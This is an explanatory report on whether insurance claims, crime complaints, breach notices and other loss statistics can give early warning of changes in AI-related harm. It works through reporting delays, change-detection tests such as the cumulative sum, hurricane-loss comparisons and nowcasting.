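# Can incident and loss statistics give early warning of changes in harm caused by AI?

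## What loss statistics record and what an early warning requires

Loss statistics measure harm that has already happened, usually called realised loss, in money, injuries or cases. Insurers count claims, police forces and consumer agencies count complaints, companies notify regulators when someone breaks into their systems, and researchers compile databases of incidents from the news. Artificial intelligence now plays a part in fraud, hacking, driving and private conversation, and governments want to know whether it is changing how much harm people suffer. Loss statistics are an obvious place to look, but they may not show a change soon enough for anyone to act on it.

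The question bears on a dispute over how much evidence AI regulation needs. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, and wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had objected to the bill on similar grounds. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, the investor Martin Casado (2024) argued that governments should keep to the existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but hold that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger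 justification than one based on demonstrated harm, especially where a less restrictive remedy exists.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of these statements and argues in response that a very high bar of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to measure or has never happened before. It also cites a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, also counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

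Both camps want evidence, but they disagree about what to do while it is still coming in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may be useless or harmful, while acting late may leave people exposed. Much of the disagreement rests on an unstated assumption about statistics. Waiting for observed harm is reasonable if the records change soon after harm does and help analysts identify the right cause. If they change years late, or for reasons unconnected with AI, waiting will mostly delay action. Whether the records are good enough may depend on the kind of harm, and it is not clear even for familiar crimes. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams well documented, but find systematic data on its prevalence and severity limited.

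### From a fraud to a statistic

One case shows how many steps can come before a harm is recorded. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as a senior executive contacted the finance director of a multinational company over WhatsApp, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). The director then joined a call with deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) of the chief executive and other senior colleagues. People Matters' *Beware! Global firm almost lost $500K to deepfake AI scam* reports that the director transferred more than US$499,000 on 26 March and became suspicious the next day, when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. The director told the bank, which told the Singapore police. On 28 March, the Singapore and Hong Kong police traced and withheld the money. The Singapore police announced the case on 7 April.

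The path has five steps. The money moved (the event), the director realised what had happened (discovery), someone told an organisation that keeps records (report), and the organisation decided what sort of case it was (classification) and released an account of it (publication). Publication came twelve days after the payment, but an annual total that includes the case would take far longer to appear.

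Many cases never reach the statistics. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), an expert panel's study for the FBI, gives several reasons. People may not know their data has been stolen unless someone notifies them. A person whose credit card is stolen tells the card issuer, gets relief and never files a police report. Companies keep quiet because they fear damage to their reputation. Some victims who do go to the local police are referred to a support organisation, which may then suggest going back to the police.

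Classification causes subtler problems. Police often code a case when they first learn of it and know little about the offender. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, may look isolated but turn out to be part of a long campaign. The meaning of a code also changes over time. The FBI's compilation of police incident reports has a field for computer equipment used in a crime, and the National Academies note that the wording in the latest manual apparently covers texting while driving. There may be no code for AI at all. The Singapore police called the March fraud a "business-related impersonation scam involving digital manipulation", which a clerk with a fixed list of offences could file as impersonation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime from the public, first tracked AI as a separate descriptor in its report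 for 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Earlier editions included such cases in the general fraud categories, so they offer no baseline.

The main kinds of record draw on different points along this path.

| Record | Step at which a case enters | Who has to act | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | Report to the insurer | A policyholder with cover for that loss | Uninsured victims; losses below the deductible |
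| Police or regulator complaint | Report to an authority | The victim, or a bank on the victim's behalf | Victims who see no point in reporting |
| Breach notice | Report by the affected organisation | A company that judges the incident serious enough | Frauds that involve no intrusion; small incidents |
| Victim survey | After discovery, with no report needed | A sampled person who recalls the event | Businesses, in household surveys; people unaware of the crime |
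| Press-based incident database | After publication in the news | A journalist, then an editor or a program | Harm that makes no news |

The March fraud would have appeared in only some of these. The police learned of it from the bank. An insurer would have learned of it only if the company had cover for such frauds, and might have paid little or nothing once the police had withheld the money. A breach notice would not normally follow, because the director was tricked into paying and there was no sign that anyone broke into a system. The main US victim survey would have missed the case because it interviews households about the preceding six months, and this victim was a company. The press reported the fraud, so an incident database could include it.

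Even when companies report incidents quickly, statistics on them may come late. A US rule that officials were still finalising when the National Academies published their study would require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the receiving agency would keep individual reports confidential. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publicly disclose a major incident within four business days of judging it material, but they may not make that judgement until well after the break-in.

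### Three factors behind every count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes three quantities. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, policies in force or conversations held. Harm per unit of exposure is how often that opportunity turns into harm. Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that reach the record in question. Their product is the count:

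recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

If E is exposure, H is the true number of harmful events and N is the number recorded, then N = E × (H/E) × (N/H). E and H cancel, so the equation holds by definition for any record in any period. For the same reason, we cannot tell from N alone which factor has changed. Suppose fraudsters make 200,000 attempts in a year, 1% succeed, and 10% of the victims report the crime.

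| Scenario | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share reported | Recorded frauds | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 200,000 | 1% | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many attempts | 400,000 | 1% | 10% | 400 | 4,000 |
| More convincing attempts | 200,000 | 2% | 10% | 400 | 4,000 |
| More willing victims | 200,000 | 1% | 20% | 400 | 2,000 |
| More attempts, less reporting | 400,000 | 1% | 5% | 200 | 4,000 |

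The recorded count doubles in three of the scenarios, but in one of them actual fraud has not changed. Victims have only become more willing to report it, perhaps after a news story or the launch of a simpler online form. In the last row, fraud doubles but the recorded count stays flat. The right response depends on which factor changed. A large increase in attempts calls for better filtering by email and telephone companies, while more convincing attempts call for stricter checks before a finance department pays. Small changes can also combine to double the count, as when each factor rises by 26%.

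An analyst has to choose the unit of exposure, and the choice affects the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin by asking how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among a given set of subjects with a given opportunity for harm. AI that sends fraudulent messages in bulk raises exposure if the unit is an attempted fraud, but it raises harm per unit of exposure if the unit is a person with an email account. Both calculations are correct, but the first seems to show that a technology is in wider use and the second that the world is more dangerous.

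Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by whether exposure and the rate of harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. They call a harm "escalating" when both are rising and "mitigating" when exposure rises but the rate falls. The distinction helps to show whether safeguards are working, but the number of victims of a "mitigating" harm can still rise each year. If exposure triples while the rate halves, the number of victims grows by half.

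The count also depends on what qualifies as one event. The National Academies' panel asks whether to count a ransomware attack on a hospital by the machine that let the attackers in, the machines they locked, or the patients who could not get treatment. A harm with no recorded incidents may still be occurring. Abraham and colleagues treat such a harm as a case of "absence of evidence", because the chance that an incident gets reported may be close to zero.

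### How AI could change harm

Insurers divide losses into frequency (the number of loss events per policy or person) and severity (the average cost of an event). AI could raise frequency by making each attempt at fraud cheaper, and severity by letting criminals impersonate someone with the authority to order large payments. If there are 1,000 frauds a year and the average loss rises from $10,000 to $20,000, total losses double from $10 million to $20 million, but a database that only counts incidents would show no change.

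The mix of victims or methods can change while the frequency and severity of losses stay the same. Fraudsters might switch from forged invoices to cloned voices, or from targeting pensioners to targeting finance departments. The total would not show this shift, and a breakdown would show it only if someone had already set up the right categories. The shift would still matter to the new victims, whose defences were designed for an older kind of crime.

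AI can also prevent harm, for instance when a bank uses it to block suspicious payments, so a loss statistic shows the net result. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberattacks. Total losses could stay flat even if the harm AI causes and the harm it prevents both changed a lot.

Early warning is hardest for rare catastrophes. If AI raised the yearly chance of some disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance of ten years without that disaster would fall only from 99% to about 90%. A decade without the disaster therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the danger has grown tenfold. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that run of successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

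### Three tests for an early warning

Any record that is to serve as an early warning of harm from AI has to pass three tests: detection, attribution and timing.

Detection means telling from the record whether harm has changed. Counts rise and fall by chance, so an analyst who raises an alarm after every bad month will catch every real change but be wrong most of the time. Statisticians can calculate the trade-off between the speed of detection and the rate of false alarms.

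Attribution means correctly judging whether AI caused the change. Fraud may rise because of a recession while commentators blame AI, or AI may drive the rise without appearing in the case files. Even a proven deepfake does not show that AI caused the loss, since the criminals in the March fraud might have got the money with an ordinary phone call. Analysts need to estimate the share of harm that would not have occurred without AI.

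A signal is timely if it arrives while action can still help, which depends on who is acting. The police had about a day to stop the March payment, while a legislature takes years to act. If an alarm comes nine months after a change and a regulator needs another twelve to bring in a rule, the rule can prevent only harm that would occur more than 21 months after the change. The rule would still be very useful against a fraud that continues for a decade, but useless if criminals had already abandoned that fraud.

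Realised losses are a lagging indicator because they change after harm occurs, while a leading indicator changes before it. The fraudsters' request for another $1.4 million produced no loss, because the director did not pay, but records of failed attempts like this one could give early warning of later successful ones. US police statistics and the household survey are both meant to cover attempts as well as completed crimes, though the National Academies caution that attempts are more likely to go unreported or even unnoticed. Whether an indicator is lagging or leading also depends on whose harm is being considered. One company's loss can serve as a warning to the next, provided that the harm comes as a series of separate events and the first is not itself catastrophic.

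## How quickly a statistical test can detect a change

Suppose an insurer receives an average of 100 claims a month and the claims arrive independently. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10 claims. A month with 120 or more claims will occur by chance about once in three years. If criminals adopted a new AI tool and the average rose by 20%, to 120, the first month after the change might look like one of these chance highs. A second and third high month would make chance a less plausible explanation, but waiting for them would delay any response.

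### Control charts and the cumulative sum

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field of change detection to the industrial quality control of the 1920s and 1930s, especially Walter Shewhart's control charts. An inspector plots each new measurement against a limit, commonly three standard deviations from the average, and investigates any point beyond it. For the insurer, the upper limit would be 130 claims. The chart is simple and picks up a large jump at once, but it ignores earlier months. Six months in a row at 118 would raise no alarm, although such a run would almost never happen by chance.

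The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, carries the evidence over from month to month. The analyst first specifies the old process and a change worth catching, here averages of 100 and 120. Each month's count x then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable x is under the new average than under the old one:

ℓ(x) = log [P(x if the average is 120) / P(x if the average is 100)] = 0.182x − 20

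The score is positive when the count exceeds 109.7 and negative when it falls short. The test adds up the scores, but goes back to zero whenever the sum would turn negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. If W did not return to zero whenever it would otherwise go negative, a few quiet years would push it far below zero, and the test would take longer to detect a real rise.

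Dividing everything by 0.182 gives the same test in claims. The test adds each month's claims minus 109.7 to a running total, and a threshold of about 18 excess claims produces roughly one false alarm in ten years. In the invented series below, the average rises to 120 claims a month after the third month.

| Month | Claims | Excess over 109.7 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −5.7 | 0 |
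| 2 | 113 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 95 | −14.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 121 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 118 | 8.3 | 21.9 (alarm) |

No single month comes near the control chart's limit of 130. But the comparison slightly favors the cumulative sum, because a limit of three standard deviations produces a false alarm only about once in 50 years. If the insurer lowers the limit to 125, the chart gives about one false alarm in ten years, as the cumulative sum does, and detects the rise in three months on average, almost as quickly as the cumulative sum. The difference is much larger when the rise is small relative to the noise. When claims rise from 10 a month to 12, a control chart with a similar rate of false alarms takes more than two years on average to detect the change, while a cumulative sum takes about one year.

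### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

A test of this kind has a detection delay, which is the time from the real change to the alarm, and a false-alarm interval, which is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative sum detected the change 60 observations after it occurred, or two months if the data were daily. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

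In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) worked out how good the trade-off can get. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

detection delay ≈ log(false-alarm interval) / I

where the logarithm is natural and I is the information that each period provides to tell the new process from the old. Formally, I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it equals the average score ℓ(x) once the change has happened. For a Poisson count that moves from an average of λ₀ to λ₁, it is λ₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀).

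*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to produce fabricated content, explains the formula intuitively. To limit false alarms to one in γ periods, the test must gather log γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm. Each period after the change adds I units on average, so the wait is log γ divided by I.

Lorden's lower bound on delay applies to every test that uses the same data, so a better algorithm cannot beat it. He judged each test by its average delay under the worst possible change date and history before the change. Page's cumulative sum approaches the bound as the false-alarm interval grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky note, that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any false-alarm interval.

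The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. For the insurer with 100 claims a month, allowing one false alarm per century instead of one per decade adds little more than a month. Small changes and small samples lengthen the delay much more, because the information gained each month is proportional to the number of events and roughly to the square of the relative change. A rise of 10% therefore yields about a quarter as much information per month as a rise of 20%.

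### A rise of 20%, worked through

Suppose the insurer accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 120 months. If claims rise from 100 to 120 a month, I is 120 × log 1.2 − 20, or 1.88 per month. Lorden's formula divides the logarithm of 120 months, 4.79, by I, which gives a delay of 2.5 months. With 10 claims a month and the same proportional rise, I is a tenth as large and the delay is 25 months.

The second figure is too pessimistic. Lorden's formula is a limit for very long false-alarm intervals, and it overstates the delay when each month carries little information. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) gives exact expressions for an idealised continuous stream of data, which link both quantities to the threshold h:

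false-alarm interval = (eʰ − h − 1) / I

detection delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / I

With a threshold of log 120, the insurer with 10 claims a month would get a false alarm only every 51 years, although it agreed to accept one every ten years. Lowering the threshold to 3.3 would restore the ten-year interval and cut the delay to about 12 months. The table applies both methods to several ways of watching for the same 20% rise in the number of claims. The next two subsections explain its last three rows.

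| What the analyst watches | Information per month | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the exact expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims a month | 1.88 | 2.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 claims a month | 0.19 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 100 claims a month, variance five times the Poisson value | 0.38 | 13 months | 8 months |
| Total dollars from 100 claims a month | 0.037 | 131 months | 31 months |
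| The same total, with each loss capped | 0.77 | 6 months | 5 months |

All these figures are averages, and some rises will take twice as long to detect. They also hold only if the insurer knows the old average exactly, knows how large a rise to look for, and has a complete count at the end of each month, which late reports usually prevent. Not knowing the size of the rise matters least, because Lorden also devised a version of the test that searches over possible sizes and is just as fast in the limit. Not knowing the old average can be a real problem, because two years of data at 10 claims a month determine it only to within about 6%, which is nearly a third of the rise the insurer hopes to find.

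### When claims arrive in clusters

Losses from cybercrime are seldom independent. One flaw in a popular program can expose hundreds of policyholders in the same week, and one gang may attack many similar companies in turn. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which is called overdispersion. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) studies a model in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. If the multiple is five, each month provides about a fifth as much information, and the detection delay for 100 claims a month grows from 2.4 months to about 8.

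An analyst who overlooks the clustering gets false alarms instead of delay. With five times the Poisson variance, the standard deviation of the monthly count is 22 claims, not 10. A control limit of 130 is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so the count will exceed it about once a year even if the underlying danger has not changed.

Epidemiologists have the same problem because infections also come in clusters. Two studies of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne disease, tried a cumulative sum based on the negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation. According to *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data*, statisticians developed this version to reduce false positives in overdispersed counts, but it does not adjust for seasons. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* gives formulas for fitting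 it from the mean u and variance σ² of a baseline period. One of the two parameters is r = u² / (σ² − u), which is 25 for a mean of 100 and a variance of 500.

A negative binomial count behaves like a Poisson count whose underlying average varies, with a relative standard deviation of 1/√r. Here that is 20%, so the underlying rate of claims typically varies from month to month by as much as the rise that the insurer wants to detect. If the same flaws and gangs affect all insurers, pooling their data would reduce the Poisson noise but not this variation. Even with unlimited claims, detecting the rise would therefore take at least about six months. It would take longer still if bad months tended to follow one another, because successive counts would then partly repeat the same evidence.

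### Counts and dollars

Total losses are usually much worse than claim counts for detecting change, although they seem a more natural measure of harm because they track the money lost. Loss sizes often have a heavy tail, so a few very large events make up much of the total. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation (sigma) of 2, the average loss is 7.4 times the median, and the largest 1% of claims account for 37% of the money on average. With 100 claims a month, about one falls in that group, and the month's total depends heavily on its size.

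The relative variance of the monthly total is then e⁴, or about 55, times that of the count. The standard deviation of the total is 74% of its average, so a 20% rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With a normal approximation for the total, the information per month is 0.037, and the exact expressions give a delay of 31 months. This is only an order of magnitude, because totals this skewed are far from normal. Lorden's formula gives 131 months, or about 11 years, which cannot be right because a test that raises a false alarm every ten years on average would react to a real increase sooner than that. The same rise can be detected in the count of claims in two or three months.

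The insurer can recover much of the lost speed by capping each loss before adding up the total. Suppose the cap is ten times the median. If the median is $10,000, a loss of $5 million then counts as $100,000. About one claim in eight hits the cap, the relative variance of the total falls from 55 times that of the claim count to 2.6 times, and the delay in detecting a change falls to about five months.

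If each loss became 20% larger while the number of claims stayed the same, a test on the count would not detect the change. A test on the average logarithm of the losses would detect it in about seven months, while a test on the raw total would again take about 31 months. Counts are therefore best for detecting a change in frequency, and logarithms for detecting a change in severity.

Taking logarithms or capping losses doesn't help if AI changes only the largest losses. Suppose impersonation of executives made frauds above $10 million more common but didn't affect smaller frauds. A capped total would hide most of that change, because capping reduces the weight of large losses. The insurer could count losses above $10 million separately, and if they rose from one a month to two, a test would need about eight months to detect the change. If a kind of loss occurs only once a decade, no transformation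 of the data can make up for having so few events.

### Live alarms and breaks found afterwards

At each date, the cumulative sum uses only the data that have arrived by then. Many published trend analyses instead use a finished series to estimate when it changed. One popular method, which researchers have also applied to databases of AI incidents, is PELT (pruned exact linear time). It divides the series into stretches with a constant average, choosing the division that minimizes the total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each break. It saves time by discarding candidate dates that can no longer be part of the best solution. The penalty keeps the method from placing a break at every small fluctuation, but it does not directly set an interval between false alarms.

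Finding a break in hindsight is easier, because the analyst can use data from both sides of it. If PELT, run on data up to 2026, places a break in early 2023, the result may be correct but is little evidence that anyone could have detected the break in 2023. Rerunning PELT every month does not make it a tested alarm, because each run is another chance to find a spurious break, and the most recent break often moves or disappears as later data come in. To judge whether a record could have given early warning, the analyst has to replay it month by month, using only the figures available at the time.

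Bayesian methods can work either way. Applied to a finished series, they give a probability for each possible date of the change. The live version, which Xie and colleagues credit to Albert Shiryaev, updates the probability that a change has already happened. It starts from a prior probability ρ that the change occurs in any given period. If p is the current probability and q = p + (1 − p)ρ allows for a change in the coming period, the new probability after a count x is

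q·e^ℓ(x) / (q·e^ℓ(x) + 1 − q)

The formula, applied to the six months in the first table with a prior chance of one change in 120 months, puts the probability that the average has risen at 2% after month 4, 16% after month 5 and 48% after month 6. The cumulative sum raises its alarm in month 6. The alarm is a good reason to investigate, but the chance that the average has really risen is still only about even. Someone who already thought AI was likely to raise fraud that year would get a higher probability from the same counts, which may be why people with different expectations react so differently to one bad quarter.

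### Watching many series, and gradual rises

Monitoring usually involves many series at once. A regulator might follow ten types of fraud in each of five regions, for a total of 50 series. If the series are independent and each produces one false alarm every ten years, the regulator gets about five false alarms a year. To reduce the total to one a decade, the regulator has to set each series to produce only one every 500 years, which makes the test slower to detect a real change. With 100 claims a month per series, the delay grows from 2.4 months to a tolerable 4.4, but with 10 claims a month it grows from 12 months to 32.

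A fine breakdown can still speed up detection. Suppose the insurer's 100 monthly claims fall into ten equal categories and all 20 extra claims land in one of them, such as voice impersonation. That category triples from 10 to 30, and a test on it would usually detect the increase in the first month, even with a threshold strict enough to account for testing ten categories. If the extra claims are spread evenly, each category rises from 10 to 12, and the same test takes about two years to detect the change. Which breakdown is better depends on how AI changes crime, and the regulator has to choose before knowing that. Choosing after seeing the data is a common mistake. Someone who scans 50 charts and writes about the most alarming one has run 50 tests, even if the article mentions only one.

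The calculations so far also assume a sudden step. Harm from AI would more plausibly grow gradually, because new tools spread over months or years. Gradual growth is harder to detect because the early months contain little evidence. If claims climb steadily from 100 to 120 a month over two years, the rise after six months is 5%, and a month at that level provides about a fifteenth as much evidence as a month at 120. The running sum from the first table tends to grow only once the rise passes 9.7%, nearly a year in. By a rough calculation, the alarm comes after a little more than a year on average, compared with two or three months for a sudden rise to 120.

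A moving baseline makes a gradual rise harder to detect. Many dashboards compare the latest month with the average of the preceding twelve. If monthly claims start at 100 and rise steadily by 10 a year, that average lags the present by six and a half months, so the latest count exceeds it by only about five claims. The gap stays the same however long the rise continues, so after a decade monthly claims have doubled without any single month standing out. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of policies and the reporting rules change.

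### Hurricane losses as a test case

Climate researchers have studied how long a growing danger takes to show in loss data. In 2011, Ryan Crompton, Roger Pielke Jr. and John McAneney combined a projection that the strongest Atlantic hurricanes will become much more common over the century with US hurricane losses from the past century, adjusted for inflation, population and wealth. Assuming the projection was correct, they calculated how long the change would take to stand out from ordinary variation. The result, reprinted in Pielke (2011), *Signals of Anthropogenic Climate Change in Disaster Data*, was 120 to 550 years depending on the climate model, and 260 years for the 18 models combined. By then, the expected damage would have more than doubled.

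The 260 years is the time needed to detect the change. Crompton stressed in *Finding the Fingerprints of Climate Change in Storm Damage*, a ClimateWire article reprinted by Scientific American, that average damage would be rising throughout. Detection would take that long because the damage figures, like the insurer's dollar totals, are noisy. Few hurricanes reach the US coast, a handful of them cause most of the damage, and a violent storm that hits an empty part of Florida costs little. The study that supplied the projection had estimated that the change would take about 60 years to emerge in the storms themselves. Thomas Knutson, one of its co-authors, told ClimateWire that "damage is not the first place to go to look for it".

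Later in 2011, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel studied the same question with different methods in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*. He simulated hurricanes striking the US coast under four climate models and estimated the damage each storm would do to a portfolio of insured property. For each model, he produced 1,000 artificial histories of damage in a gradually warming climate. He counted an increase in damage as detectable once fewer than 5% of those histories still showed a downward trend. That took 40, 113 and 170 years in three of the models. In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and the decline was still not clearly detectable after 200 years.

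Emanuel also argued that the date of emergence is the wrong guide to action. In the fastest model, the range of likely accumulated damage in a warming climate differed appreciably from the range in a stable one after only 25 years. He wrote that anyone planning for the coming decades would want to know that long before a trend passes a strict statistical test.

The reply weakens the original finding in one respect. Emergence times between 40 and 550 years show that detection time depends heavily on how large a change the models project, so detecting a change in loss data does not always take centuries. Pielke, in a later newsletter, still counts the reply as confirmation, because Emanuel's models projected much larger changes than Pielke's own source did and only one of them produced a signal within a century. He has a point, because the separation after 25 years is between two sets of 1,000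 simulated histories, and the real world supplies only one. An observer with 25 years of actual losses could not tell with any confidence which set they came from. Emanuel's argument is a good reason to act on a model one trusts, but it does not make a change detectable any sooner from the losses themselves.

The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Crompton, Pielke and McAneney concluded that climate decisions would have to be made before the loss data were conclusive, and that this strengthened the case for measures to reduce disaster risk. The emergence dates also depend on the confidence level required. According to Pielke, accepting 90% instead of 95% would bring them forward by about 40 years. Researchers in this field have conventionally preferred to avoid false alarms, as Knutson (2019) notes in an assessment of storm records, and this preference makes detection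 slower.

Most differences between AI and the climate make detection easier, at least for common crimes. Harm from AI may change over years instead of a century, and the information that data provide about a change grows with the square of the change's size. There are also far more events. A database that receives 1,000 fraud reports a month gathers more cases in a day than the US coast has hurricane landfalls in a decade. For harms like these, the delays in the insurer's example are a better guide than Emanuel's or Crompton's. Cyberattacks that disable a power grid are more like hurricanes, because they are rare and their costs vary enormously.

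Unlike analysts of AI harm, the hurricane researchers had a century of losses to work with and knew what to adjust for. A hurricane in 1926 was the same kind of event as one in 2006, and wind speed measures the danger independently of insurance claims. Records of AI-related harm go back a few years at most, and both criminals' methods and record-keepers' categories have changed in that time.

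## Reporting delays and how they are corrected

A cumulative sum can detect a 20% rise in claims within two or three months, but only if the analyst has a complete count at the end of each month. The count for a month keeps growing long after the month ends, because victims need time to notice a loss and report it. Counts are therefore always least complete for the latest months, where a change in harm would first appear.

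### From discovery to settlement

The time it takes to discover an intrusion varies widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by the security company Mandiant, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,250 incidents that the US law firm handled, gives a median of three days but a mean of 29, because a few intrusions stay hidden for a very long time. IBM's annual study of breached companies found a mean of 183 days, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The three studies draw on different clients and kinds of attack, so none of these figures can be taken as the delay for breaches in general.

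How quickly a victim discovers a crime depends a lot on whether the criminal wants them to know. Mandiant found that attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Thieves who divert a payment prefer to go unnoticed, and a year earlier BakerHostetler reported a median of 18 days between the thieves' first access to an account and the discovery of the fraudulent transfer.

Companies then have to investigate the incident and notify people. In BakerHostetler's 2025 cases, the median forensic investigation took 23 days, and the median time from discovery to notification was 59 days. Notification has become slower since 2018, when the firm's clients typically took nine days to discover an incident and 33 more to notify people, though discovery has become faster. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) measures the whole interval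 from breach to report in eight US states that publish both dates. For breaches affecting at least 500 Californians, the average delay grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 quarters in late 2021.

Liability claims are slower still. ECRI's *Average Duration of Malpractice Claims, Common Contributing Factors* (2013) summarises a study of 40,916 US physicians, which found that patients filed malpractice claims 22.8 months after the incident on average and that resolving a claim took another 20.3 months. In the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 medical malpractice annual report* (2025), claims that closed in 2024 had been open for 27.1 months on average, the longest since the state began collecting data in 2008. Among claims that led to a payment, those that closed within a year cost $309,301 on average, while those that took at least three years cost $1.2 million.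 The first settlements for a new kind of injury may therefore understate its average cost. If people injured by AI products have to sue for compensation, settlement data will probably lag the injuries by years.

### The claims triangle

Insurers have to set aside money for losses that have happened but have not yet been reported to them, which they call "incurred but not reported" (IBNR) claims. To estimate these, actuaries arrange past claims in a triangular table by the month of the event and how long each claim took to arrive. The invented example below shows what an insurer would know at the end of April if every claim arrived within three months of the month of the event.

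| Month of event | Reported by end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Estimated final count | Not yet reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 68 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| February | 42 | 72 | 90 | | 100 | 10 |
| March | 40 | 70 | | | 100 | 30 |
| April | 48 | | | | 120 | 72 |

A chart of the claims received so far would show 100 for January, 90 for February, 70 for March and 48 for April, so claims would seem to have halved when they have probably risen. Sangari and Stransky (2021) describe this "false diminishing trend" in a commercial database of cyber events, where some events take up to ten years to appear. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) shows reporting delays in public data on US breaches. By the end of January 2022, organisations had reported only five of that month's breaches. They reported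 another 18 in February, and by December the total was 91.

The chain-ladder method fills in the empty part of the triangle by assuming that recent months will develop as earlier ones did. For events in January to March, the insurer had 120 claims at the end of the month of the event and 210 a month later, so the count grew by a factor of 1.75. The next two factors are 1.29 (180/140) and 1.11 (100/90). Multiplying April's 48 claims by all three factors gives an estimated total of 120. The insurer multiplies March's latest count by the last two factors and February's by the last one, and estimates 112 unreported claims across the three months.

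### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists face the same problem, since days or weeks may pass before an infection is reported to the health authorities. They call the solution nowcasting. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) extends the chain-ladder method to disease counts, and notes that an earlier Bayesian nowcast corrected reports of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany. Abraham and colleagues apply a nowcast to AI incidents, where reporting delays range from a median of one day for recent deepfakes to a mean of 170 days for self-driving cars.

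In its simplest form, a nowcast divides the reports received so far by the share that has normally arrived by that age:

estimated count = reports so far / share normally in by now

In the insurer's case, 40% of a month's claims normally arrive within the month. If the true average rises from 100 to 120, the insurer will receive about 48 reports instead of 40, and dividing 48 by 0.4 gives a nowcast of 120. The nowcast is right on average but less precise than a complete count. A complete Poisson count of 120 has a standard error of √120, or about 11. The nowcast has a standard error of √48/0.4, or about 17, because the division magnifies the chance variation in the 48 reports. The rise of 20 claims is therefore only slightly larger than the standard error of a single month's nowcast.

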